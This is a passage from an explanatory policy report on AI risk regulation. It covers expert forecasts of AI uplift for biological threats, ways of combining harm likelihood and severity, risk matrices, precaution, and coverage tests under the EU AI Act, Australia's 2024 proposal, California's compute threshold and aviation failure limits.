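AI had already passed the virology test when the study appeared. Together with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thought it likely that models had also reached another of the listed abilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. But nobody has shown that AI enables half of all non-experts to make the virus in the influenza scenario, and in the laboratory trial only about one in twenty people with AI completed even the three core tasks.

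Taken literally, the median expert's answer implies that a regulator should now use 1.5% a year. But participants may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be a great help in a laboratory, and the trial suggests that a model can have one ability without the other. Ten years without such an epidemic would hardly show which estimate is right, since the chance of that is about 97% at 0.3% a year and about 86% at 1.5%.

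The laboratory trial offered a quicker check because its results would arrive within months. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
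| All 77 respondents (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, even though the virologists knew the work best. But the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this single trial is weak evidence for preferring general forecasters to specialists.

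Across the two studies, respondents expected models to master the written test years later than the models did, but expected too much of the same generation of models in the laboratory. A regulator therefore can't correct such forecasts by moving them all in the same direction.

Respondents to the second survey put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, although AI had already passed the virology test. They were a different group, and their definition also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion, so their estimate doesn't clearly contradict the earlier scenario figure of 1.5%. Still, it is a reason not to read the 1.5% as a current estimate.

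After Parry and colleagues revealed the trial's results, 65 respondents answered again. 26 lowered their outbreak forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, and the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%. So they thought laboratory success was relevant to the risk of an outbreak, but expected the risk to grow much more slowly than the success rate.

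Forecasts like these are usable when a decision can't wait and no better source exists, especially for judging which developments would change the risk. They deserve more trust when the same people have also made forecasts that can be checked, as they have here. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks had no such check. But skill at predicting the result of a trial that ends within months may not carry over to predicting events that almost never happen.

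### Reporting the uncertainty

The median estimate in the second survey was 0.3%, but respondents disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Giving no estimate is honest about the evidence, but a regulator still has to decide whether to act.

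A usable estimate includes a range and an explanation of how it was produced. For the chatbot, a developer might report "0 to 3 serious injuries per 10,000 conversations, at 95% confidence, from 10,000 independent tests of the March version, with no hostile users". A reader can then see that the range doesn't cover attackers or the April version. The explanation matters because ranges of the same width can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The interval from the laboratory trial reflects chance variation in a small sample, so a bigger trial would narrow it. The outbreak forecasts are spread out because the forecasters disagree, and asking more people might not narrow that spread.

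The regulator then has to say which part of the range it acts on. "The middle" could mean the median or the average. If five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, but the average is about 2.3%. Someone calculating expected deaths would normally want the average, but here most of it comes from the one forecaster who answered 10%. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much that answer raises the average.

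Acting on a middle estimate is reasonable when harms are frequent and reversible, because errors soon show up in the records and the regulator can adjust. The upper end is safer when the first mistake could cause severe, irreversible harm. Using the upper end also gives developers a reason to test more, since more clean tests lower it. But regulators would then be strictest with whoever has the least data, which may be a small firm that has a harmless product but can't afford 30 million tests.

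## Combining likelihood and severity into one judgement

A regulator with estimates of each harm's severity and likelihood still has to decide which systems to deal with first. That decision depends heavily on how the regulator combines the two estimates. The following example uses invented numbers for four AI systems, each with only one possible harm.

| System | Chance of harm in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected harm per year |
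|---|---|---|---|
| A: a shop's chatbot that misstates refund terms | 0.9 | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| B: software that screens loan applications | 0.1 | $20 million | $2 million |
| C: software that balances a regional power grid | 0.001 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| D: a general-purpose model that could help an attacker disable many companies' networks | 0.00001 | $50 billion | $0.5 million |

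Expected harm is the probability of a harm (p) multiplied by its severity (s). If a system could cause several harms, the regulator calculates this for each one and adds the results. Here is what the regulator would do with the same facts under four different rules.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected harm above $0.8 million | Selects A, B and C |
| Probability-first: a chance of at least 5%, then a loss of at least $1 million | Selects A and B |
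| Severity-first: a loss of at least $100 million, then a chance of at least one in a million | Selects C and D |
| Severity weighting: rank by p × s^1.5 | Puts D first, then C, B and A |

### Expected harm and the price of preventing it

Courts have long used expected harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. A careful owner takes the precaution if its burden is smaller than that expected loss.

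Suppose a guardrail costs $600,000 a year and removes the whole risk. It passes Hand's test for A, B and C, but not for D, where it would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm. If it only halves the chance of harm, it passes for B alone. A $50,000 guardrail that halves D's risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year, five times its cost, even though D has the lowest expected harm of the four. So a cut-off such as $0.8 million works only as a rough first sort, because the large risks above it may not be the ones a regulator can reduce cheaply.

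In a fuller version, which Gasiola and colleagues call a balancing analysis, the regulator also counts the benefits of the system's purpose and the costs of regulation, including the regulator's own.

The main argument for using expected harm is that it keeps average losses as low as possible for a given budget. This is most convincing when there are many similar risks. A hundred independent systems like B would fail about ten times a year and cost about $200 million, and the regulator would soon notice if the estimate was wrong. A single system like D would cause harm once in 100,000 years on average. The loss would be zero in almost every year and $50 billion in a year when it failed, so no year's loss would match the average of $500,000.

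Gasiola and colleagues describe a blind spot of expected harm, where a regulator could class an extreme but improbable harm as minimal risk. This raises two worries that call for different remedies. The probability may be wrong, and even if it is right, a very large loss may deserve more attention than its contribution to expected harm would give it.

### When nobody is sure of the probability

The table gives D's probability more precisely than anyone could know it. Suppose analysts think the probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10,000. They might well report one in 100,000, which is halfway between the two in powers of ten. But the average of the two is about one in 20,000. Using the average raises D's expected harm from $0.5 million to about $2.5 million, which moves D from last place to first without giving severity any extra weight.

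This happens because the two possible errors differ greatly in size. At a probability of one in a million, D's expected harm is $50,000 a year, and at one in ten thousand it is $5 million. A's expected harm can't rise by a similar factor, because a 90% chance can rise only to 100%. A regulator who uses expected harm should therefore average over the plausible probabilities, or it will tend to underrate rare harms.

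The same figures show what better information is worth. If a guardrail for D costs $1 million a year and removes the whole risk, the regulator should require it on the present estimate. A study that established which probability is right would have an even chance of leading the regulator to drop the guardrail. Dropping it would save $1 million a year and add $50,000 of expected harm, a net gain of $950,000. The study is therefore worth up to half that, $475,000, for each year that the guardrail would have run.

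### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. Officials colour the cells in advance, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high, and then place each hazard in a cell. Touzet and colleagues note that the British government's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Staff can fill in a matrix quickly and without exact figures.

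A very simple matrix might define "likely" as a chance of at least 5% and "severe" as a loss of at least $100 million, and rate a system that meets only one of the two tests as medium risk. All four systems would then be medium risk. A fifth system, E, with a 4% chance of a $90 million loss, narrowly misses both tests and would be rated low risk, yet its expected harm is $3.6 million, more than that of any of the others.

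In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that errors like this come from the method itself. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof plainly.

The grid has severity along the bottom and likelihood up the side, both starting from zero. A line joining all the points with the same expected harm slopes downwards, because a higher severity has to go with a lower likelihood. The cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so the line can't follow them and cuts through cells.

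Cox then sets a weak requirement, that every point in a red cell should have a higher expected harm than every point in a green one. If a red cell and a green cell share a border, the equal-risk line through the middle of that border slopes, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it. Some green points therefore have more expected harm than some red ones, which breaks the requirement, so a yellow cell has to separate the red cell from the green one.

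A similar argument shows that no cell in the bottom row or the left-hand column can be red. Cox found that, with two more conditions requiring gradual changes of colour and consistent colouring, every cell in that row and column must be green.

D belongs in the bottom row, so a matrix that met these conditions would have to put it in the lowest class. But many officials would colour the cell for rare catastrophes red. They may be right to, but doing so gives severity extra weight, and readers of the matrix can't tell how much.

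Risk matrices do worst when more severe harms are less likely. In his abstract, Cox calls them "worse than useless" in that case, and Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example. It scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and assumes that likelihood equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and each scale is split at 0.5, a hazard that scores 0.375 on both counts as low risk, and the product of its scores is about 0.14. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 counts as medium risk, but its product is 0.065. In this case every hazard in the medium cells has a smaller product than every hazard in the low cell, so tossing a coin would give a better ranking.

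Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because decades of safety work have made serious accidents rare. The four AI systems also follow it. To test how much it matters in practice, the researchers placed 12 infections that can spread through Canadian blood transfusions in a matrix. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but infections in the medium class still had higher calculated risks than those in the low class, so the matrix ranked the two classes correctly. However, risks within the low class differed by a factor of 1,000, and misrankings appeared once the researchers added invented cases based on a curve fitted to the data.

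This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers assigned the severity scores themselves, using the same categories as the matrix, so some of the agreement was built in. They advise keeping matrices as a way to start a discussion but not using them to make the decision. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions.

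A reasonable compromise for AI systems is the method Vatanpour and colleagues describe from drinking water safety in Alberta. Officials there assign numbers to likelihood and severity, multiply them, and only then plot the result on the matrix. The numbers may be poor, but anyone who puts a system in the "5% or more" band has already made a rough estimate, and writing it down lets others check it. Numbers also let the regulator add risks together and see that a thousand green systems may do more damage than one red one, which a matrix alone cannot show.

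### Screening on one factor first

In severity-first screening, as Gasiola and colleagues describe it, only systems above a severity cut-off get a likelihood estimate. Probability-first screening estimates severity only for systems above a likelihood cut-off. Screening is usually meant to save effort, since likelihood can take a lot of work to estimate. Severity-first screening may save less than it seems to, because the frequent harms it drops, such as A's, are the ones whose likelihood is easiest to estimate.

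Gasiola and colleagues say that the order matters, but it changes the result only because the cut-offs change with it. A regulator who requires a loss of at least $100 million and a chance of at least one in a million will end up with C and D whichever test it applies first. In the example, the regulator is strict about the factor it checks first and lenient about the other. The order also affects what the regulator learns. If it starts with a strict probability test, it drops C and D before asking how much damage they could do.

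Probability-first screening focuses on harms that people are already suffering, where records can show within a year or two whether a rule helped, but it misses harms that haven't happened yet. Severity-first screening guards against harms that leave no chance to learn from a mistake. But in the example it leaves out B, which has the highest expected harm of the original four. The hundred systems like B would cost about $200 million a year, though no single failure would reach the $100 million cut-off.

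Both rules leave out E, which has the most expected harm. Both also encourage developers to report one risk as several smaller ones. The maker of B could divide its 10% chance of failure among three causes, each with a chance of about 3.3%, so that each falls below the 5% cut-off. The total expected harm would still be $2 million.

The one-in-a-million floor in the severity-first rule saves the regulator from having to study every disaster that anyone could imagine, but it may also make the decision depend on the least certain number in the file. For example, the lower of the two estimates for D falls exactly on the cut-off.

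### Giving severe harms extra weight

A regulator can avoid cut-offs by multiplying the probability by the severity raised to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, a loss ten times as large counts about 32 times as much. At that power, with losses in millions of dollars, A scores 0.9, B 8.9, C 31.6 and D 112.

There is a good argument for giving very large disasters some extra weight. They can overwhelm the hospitals, insurers and governments that would otherwise help people recover, so the damage may grow faster than the number of people hit. But if the severity estimate already includes those effects, adding extra weight counts them twice.

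A particular power is much harder to justify. In this example, B, C and D tie at a power of about 1.18, with B first at any lower power and D first at any higher one. A regulator who chose 1.1 and one who chose 1.3 would rank these three systems in opposite orders, and neither could cite data that favoured its choice.

Giving severity extra weight also treats victims unequally. If severity is the number of deaths, a power of 1.5 makes 1,000 deaths in one disaster count as much as about 31,600 deaths that happen one at a time. Families bereaved by ordinary accidents might fairly ask why those deaths count for less. A regulator who can afford to remove only one risk, and chooses D over B because of the extra weight, also accepts average losses $1.5 million a year higher on the original estimates.

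### When the extremes decide the total

The economist Martin Weitzman worried about extreme outcomes for a different reason, that they might determine the whole calculation. Suppose B, C and D are three possible harms from a single system. Each is 50 times worse than the one before and 100 times rarer, so they contribute $2 million, $1 million and $0.5 million to expected harm. If the pattern went on forever, the total would approach $4 million. But if each harm were only 25 times rarer than the last, the contributions would be $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and so on, and the total would grow without limit.

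Both distributions have fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially, but only the second has a tail fat enough to make the total infinite.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that extreme events are too rare for us to learn from experience how fat the tail of the probability distribution is, and that this uncertainty itself makes the tail fatter. Under a common economic assumption about how strongly people want to avoid ruin, the expected loss can then become infinite unless the analyst imposes a limit, such as a finite value on the survival of civilisation. He called this result the dismal theorem.

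Weitzman's example was global warming. Starting from 22 studies and allowing for further feedbacks, he assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He admitted these figures were "wildly uncertain", but he objected to analysts treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero.

Weitzman was much less sure how to act on the theorem. He asked whether following it literally would freeze all progress, and wrote that he did not know how much extra caution it justified. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes but felt, on little more than intuition, that none was nearly as critical as climate change. He was writing in 2009, so his ranking is little guide to the AI systems of 2026.

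Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. The result requires a fat tail, but it also depends on how strongly people dislike extreme losses. The scores for the four systems likewise depend on how much weight extreme losses get. Plain expected harm shrinks at each step from B to D, but with a power of 1.5 the scores grow about three and a half times at each step, so the total would be infinite if the pattern continued.

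Nordhaus also thought the assumption about ruin led to absurd choices. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, people should pay however small the chance of a collision, even one in ten billion. In practice, societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention is extremely expensive.

He also tested the theorem against history. Ice core records suggested an upper limit of about 12°C on warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Output declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 did not appear to have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. The ice core limit is a good answer to the claim that warming has no known bound. The output data are less persuasive, because Weitzman's point was about kinds of disaster that have never happened, and 57 years of records can't contain those.

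For AI, the infinite total is probably a distraction, because the world has a finite number of people and a finite amount of property, so any sum of money that represents their loss is finite. But the answer may still depend on extremes that nobody can estimate well. Nordhaus illustrates a useful check with building rules near an earthquake fault. Analysts first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then for those with at least a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault stops changing, they can stop. A regulator could do the same for D's possible harms. If its choice of guardrail kept changing, it would at least know that the decision depended on guesswork about the extremes.

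He also points out that if no available measure would prevent the worst outcome, that outcome gives no reason to prefer one measure to another, however severe it is.

### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to delay protection against serious harm. In EU law, it has long justified preventive measures on health, safety and the environment. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has tried to work out when the principle makes sense.

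In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For an AI model, this could mean a gradual release that the developer can still halt. When a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case.

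Under the maximin rule, the most extreme form of precaution, the regulator picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Probability doesn't affect the choice, so D would come first even if its chance of harm were one in a trillion. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably reduce well-being, but found it attractive under certain conditions.

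One such condition is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't attach probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024) returned to this case in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought maximin reasonable when nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about a gamble's possible gains, and the gamble could have an unacceptable outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on the same conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. That addition is sensible, but it reintroduces a rough judgement of probability.

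Sunstein objects that the argument for maximin is close to trivial when precaution means giving up almost nothing, and that in real disputes it usually means giving up a lot. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing large gains in money, health and safety. He notes that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly out of date.

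Precaution can also lead to deaths. Suppose D also helps doctors and saves one life a year. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, withdrawing D would cost nearly three times the expected harm it prevents, even at the higher probability of one in ten thousand. This is an argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against a guardrail that leaves the medical benefit intact.

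Before resorting to maximin, a regulator can try breakeven analysis. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worthwhile whatever the probabilities within that range. For D, a guardrail that costs $1 million a year and prevents a $50 billion loss breaks even at a probability of one in 50,000. Officials only have to judge whether the true probability is above or below that threshold. Here they can't tell, because one estimate is above it and the other is below. But a $40,000 guardrail would pay for itself even at a probability of one in a million.

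### Does the EU's AI Act put severity first?

The AI Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity, and the European Commission has presented no specific method for doing so. In their August 2026 paper, Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, alongside weighing harms against purposes and regulatory costs.

They rely on three parts of the Act. Article 5(1)(h) bans police, with some exceptions, from using live biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places, and it has no probability test. They read the list of high-risk uses in Annex III as covering only uses with severe effects. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, which looks like a check on probability that comes after a check on severity.

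The face recognition ban is weaker evidence than it seems that the Act departs from a pure expected-harm rule. Gasiola and colleagues contrast the Act with such a rule, which would treat a very severe but extremely unlikely interference with rights as a mild risk. But live face recognition interferes with the privacy of everyone it scans, so the probability of interference is close to 100% whenever police use it. A legislator who cared only about expected harm could therefore have written the same ban.

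Other bans include probability in their wording. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerabilities if it causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. Gasiola and colleagues treat this as a second step after the severity test. A system must meet both tests to be illegal, so their order doesn't affect the result. The result depends on how demanding each test is, and "reasonably likely" is demanding. A manipulative system with D's one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster would hardly meet it, but one that often caused significant harm would.

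The Annex III list includes hiring and credit, where software can do moderate harm to very many people. It is hard to tell whether legislators included those uses because they rated each wrongful refusal as severe or because there are so many wrongful refusals.

Article 6(3) fits the severity-first reading best, because the area of use is considered before the particular system. Even so, the test is whether the system poses a significant "risk", which the Act defines by both likelihood and severity. Article 7 counts against that reading, because it lets the Commission add a use to the list if its risk is equal to or greater than that of uses already there. On a plain reading, a use that causes frequent, moderate harm could qualify if its risk equals that of a listed use that causes rare, severe harm.

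The Act also has exceptions that a rule based only on probability and severity could not produce. It bans emotion recognition at work but permits it for medical or safety reasons. The interference with the worker may be equally likely and serious in both cases, and only the purpose differs. Gasiola and colleagues use this example to show that the Act balances harms against purposes.

Severity-first is therefore a workable way to apply the high-risk rules, and the Commission could adopt it in guidance. The Act doesn't require it, and several clauses fit expected harm at least as well. If the Commission doesn't specify a method, developers will choose their own, and a developer with a product like D would have a strong reason to prefer expected harm at the middle estimate.

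### Matching the rule to the harm

Expected harm is a good measure for frequent harms that people can recover from, such as those from A and B, because errors soon become apparent. Screening by probability first makes sense for these harms only as a shortcut, when staff have too many systems to rate and already have complaint figures.

For rare and irreversible harms, such as the worst attack from D, the regulator should first screen by severity to decide which systems deserve an expensive study of likelihood. It should then assess expected harm, averaged over the plausible probabilities, and count what the precaution would destroy as well as what it would prevent. If it still gives severity extra weight, it should publish that weight. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case (maximin) is defensible when the probabilities are truly unknown, the threat is credible and the guardrail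 sacrifices little.

Some harms are both frequent and irreversible, such as deaths from a widely used medical tool. A ranking by expected harm will usually put these near the top already, if the regulator counts them across all users rather than one incident at a time.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the remaining risks. AI regulators can copy only part of this for now, because AI developers don't understand their models well enough to show that a particular failure can't happen, as engineers often can from a design.

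A regulator that used expected harm for every system and added a severity-first screen for catastrophes would select all four original systems and E. Using both rules includes systems that one rule alone would leave out, but it doesn't shorten the list.

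## Deciding which systems the rules cover and how much risk is tolerable

A regulator that can rank systems by risk still has to write a rule that lets each company work out whether its product is covered. The rule can impose costs on a harmless product or leave out a dangerous one, and changes that reduce one error usually increase the other. Governments have tried or proposed defining coverage by lists of uses, general principles, and technical measures such as the computing power used to train a model.

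### Lists of uses

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, which an employer or a rejected job applicant's lawyer can check in a few minutes. But a list covers only what its drafters thought to include. Companion chatbots aren't on it, and neither is software that private landlords use to choose tenants, unless it judges the tenants' creditworthiness.

A list can also cover harmless products. The Human Technology Institute's submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gives the example of a hospital tool that manages stationery, which the law would cover if it treated all AI in health care as high-risk. The same law might miss a supermarket system that matched shoppers' faces to their social media profiles, because supermarkets seem less risky than hospitals. This is a good argument against listing whole sectors, but a much weaker one against the EU's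 list, which names particular uses, including biometric identification.

For AI inside regulated products, the EU asks whether the AI is a safety component and whether the product needs an outside check. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrowed this test. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the rules, unlike software that stops the doors closing on a passenger.

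### Australia's six principles

Australia's abandoned 2024 proposal relied on principles instead. An organisation deciding whether its use of AI was high-risk would have had to consider the risk of harm to:

- (a) a person's human rights
- (b) a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) a person's legal position, reputation or something of similar importance
- (d) groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
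- (e) the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

Principle (f) covered the severity and extent of all these harms. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources treated likelihood as one consideration under (f), alongside the number of people affected and the effectiveness of any precautions, rather than making likelihood a separate principle.

Principles can cover uses that nobody listed. Principle (c) would probably have covered the landlord's software, because the department mentioned access to housing from private as well as public providers. In the department's workplace examples, software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, and software that draws up staff rosters could be, for instance if it ignored employees' duties as carers. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be.

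Industry groups wanted a clearer test. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) called the principles "too ambiguous" and asked whether a use became high-risk by breaching one principle, several or all of them. It warned that if one was enough, principles (a) and (e) could catch uses with little risk, and that principle (f) had no measure of severity. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* said the bank could not tell whether a forecasting model it used would count as high-risk when the model was only one of many inputs to a policy decision.

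These objections are largely right. The department did tell organisations to consider the principles as a whole, which suggests that a minor problem under one of them would not be enough to bring a system under the rules. But it gave no cut-off, so two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same rostering software.

The association's own remedy, however, was to emphasise (b), health and safety, and to call a system high-risk only if it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm. Taken literally, this would leave a large gap, because it would exclude hiring software that discriminates against women, which threatens nobody's safety and may cause harm over years.

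The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney defended a test based on principles. Its co-director Edward Santow sat on the expert group that advised the department. The institute argued that lists offer less certainty than they seem to, because companies will dispute what each entry covers and may misdescribe how they use a system. It would treat a listed use as evidence of high risk, to be weighed with other factors, including likelihood and public benefits. It also proposed letting companies ask a regulator to review how they had classified their own systems, and said such reviews could be compulsory in some settings, such as weapons.

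The review is the most useful part of this reply because, if the regulator published its decisions, later companies could follow them and the principles would gradually become easier to apply. The principles would still be vague in the first few years. The association also favoured combining principles with a short list of examples, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how far being on the list should determine whether a system is covered.

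### Letting companies exempt themselves

The EU deals with harmless products on its list by letting companies opt out. Under Article 6(3), a company can conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. The Act gives four situations in which this may be so:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
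- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Software that predicts how well each applicant would perform therefore can't use the exemption.

The 2026 amendment did not change these conditions, since its additions to Article 6 concern only safety components and product checks. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer register exempted systems in the EU's database, but legislators kept registration and reduced the information required. Companies do not need approval of their assessment before they put an exempted system on the market, but according to the EU regulation's preamble, they must still document the assessment beforehand, and national authorities can ask to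 see it.

Here is how a company could use that freedom. Suppose its software checks whether job applications include the required certificates and sets incomplete ones aside, which the company calls preparatory work. In a year it handles 100,000 applications and wrongly sets aside 50, all of them from the 2,500 applicants with foreign certificates (the figures are invented). The company could report the likelihood of harm in several ways:

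| What the company measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors per application | 1 in 2,000 |
| Errors per applicant with a foreign certificate | 1 in 50 |
| Chance of at least one error in a year | Almost 100% |
| Errors in a test of 200 applications with local certificates | None |

Every row is accurate, but a company seeking the exemption would prefer the first or the last. It could also report only the lower end of a statistical range, which, as Gasiola and colleagues note, keeps regulatory requirements to a minimum. Even if the 200 test applications had been a fair sample, finding no errors in them would be compatible with an error rate of about 1.5%, or 1,500 people a year.

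Guidance could remove much of this discretion by fixing the event, the period and the groups in advance. For this software, it could require the number of wrongful exclusions per year and the rate for the worst-affected group. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, offer practical examples to help companies classify their products. The Commission states in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

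### Counting computing power

General-purpose models are hard to classify by use because they have so many uses. The department proposed to cover all of them, and defined them as models that people can use, or adapt, for a variety of purposes. The Reserve Bank of Australia pointed out that this definition might include even a simple statistical model that classifies flowers, because someone could redesign it to classify trees.

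A threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids that argument. Developers can estimate the number before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and applies extra duties, but below the 10²⁶ that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

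The Australian Information Industry Association objected that the EU's limit equates computing power with risk and may soon be obsolete. Some evidence now supports this objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

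Whether SB 53 misses most of Anthropic's models depends on how their compute is counted. Under the statute, the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. If a developer took the model in the example above and spent another 8 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁶. The law would then cover the resulting model, although neither stage reaches the limit alone. Kaplan's statement shows a gap in the law only if his totals include the same stages, including the training of any earlier model that a release builds on.

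If some of the most capable models can be trained below SB 53's limit of 10²⁶ operations, the law has a serious gap. A developer that has trained even one model above the limit has duties under the law, and large developers must publish a safety framework. But the framework and the reports due at each release have to cover only models above the limit, so a developer could release one of the most capable models without such a report. The gap would widen as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in one year would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definition of a frontier model every year, which should help if legislators act on them.

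Here is how the tests treat five systems.

| System | EU rules | Australia's 2024 proposal | California's compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Private landlord's software for choosing tenants | Missed, unless it judges creditworthiness | Probably covered | Missed |
| Software that fills in payroll forms | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
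| Central bank's forecasting model | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Frontier model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered by the EU's lower compute limit | Covered, like all general-purpose models | Missed |

A compute threshold is no use for hiring software, which can do harm with very little computing power. For general-purpose models, it works best as an easy way to decide which ones to test. A low threshold will include some models that turn out to be harmless, but a developer that can pay for that much computing can usually afford the tests. The test results and the developer's release plans are a better basis than compute for deciding which models should face heavier duties.

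### How rare a failure must be in aviation

A covered company also needs to know when its system is safe enough. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, but it sets no figure. Aviation regulators do set figures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes limits the average probability of a failure according to its effect:

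| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much less safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure, one in a billion flight hours, is derived from the historical accident rate. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so it allots each one a hundredth of that rate. The rules also require that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe.

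An AI regulator could copy the principle that worse failures must be rarer, but it could not simply copy the numbers. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would happen about once a century in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, while one with the same chance per conversation would happen about once a year in a chatbot that has a billion conversations a year.

Proving that a system meets the limit is harder still. Aircraft makers do it by combining the failure rates of parts instead of flying a billion hours. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for two copies of one AI model, because they share the same faults. For mistakes in ordinary software, aviation regulators require a strict development process rather than relying on such probabilities,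 with more checks where a mistake would do more damage. That process may be easier to copy for AI than the one-in-a-billion limit.

### Britain's upper limit and the duty below it

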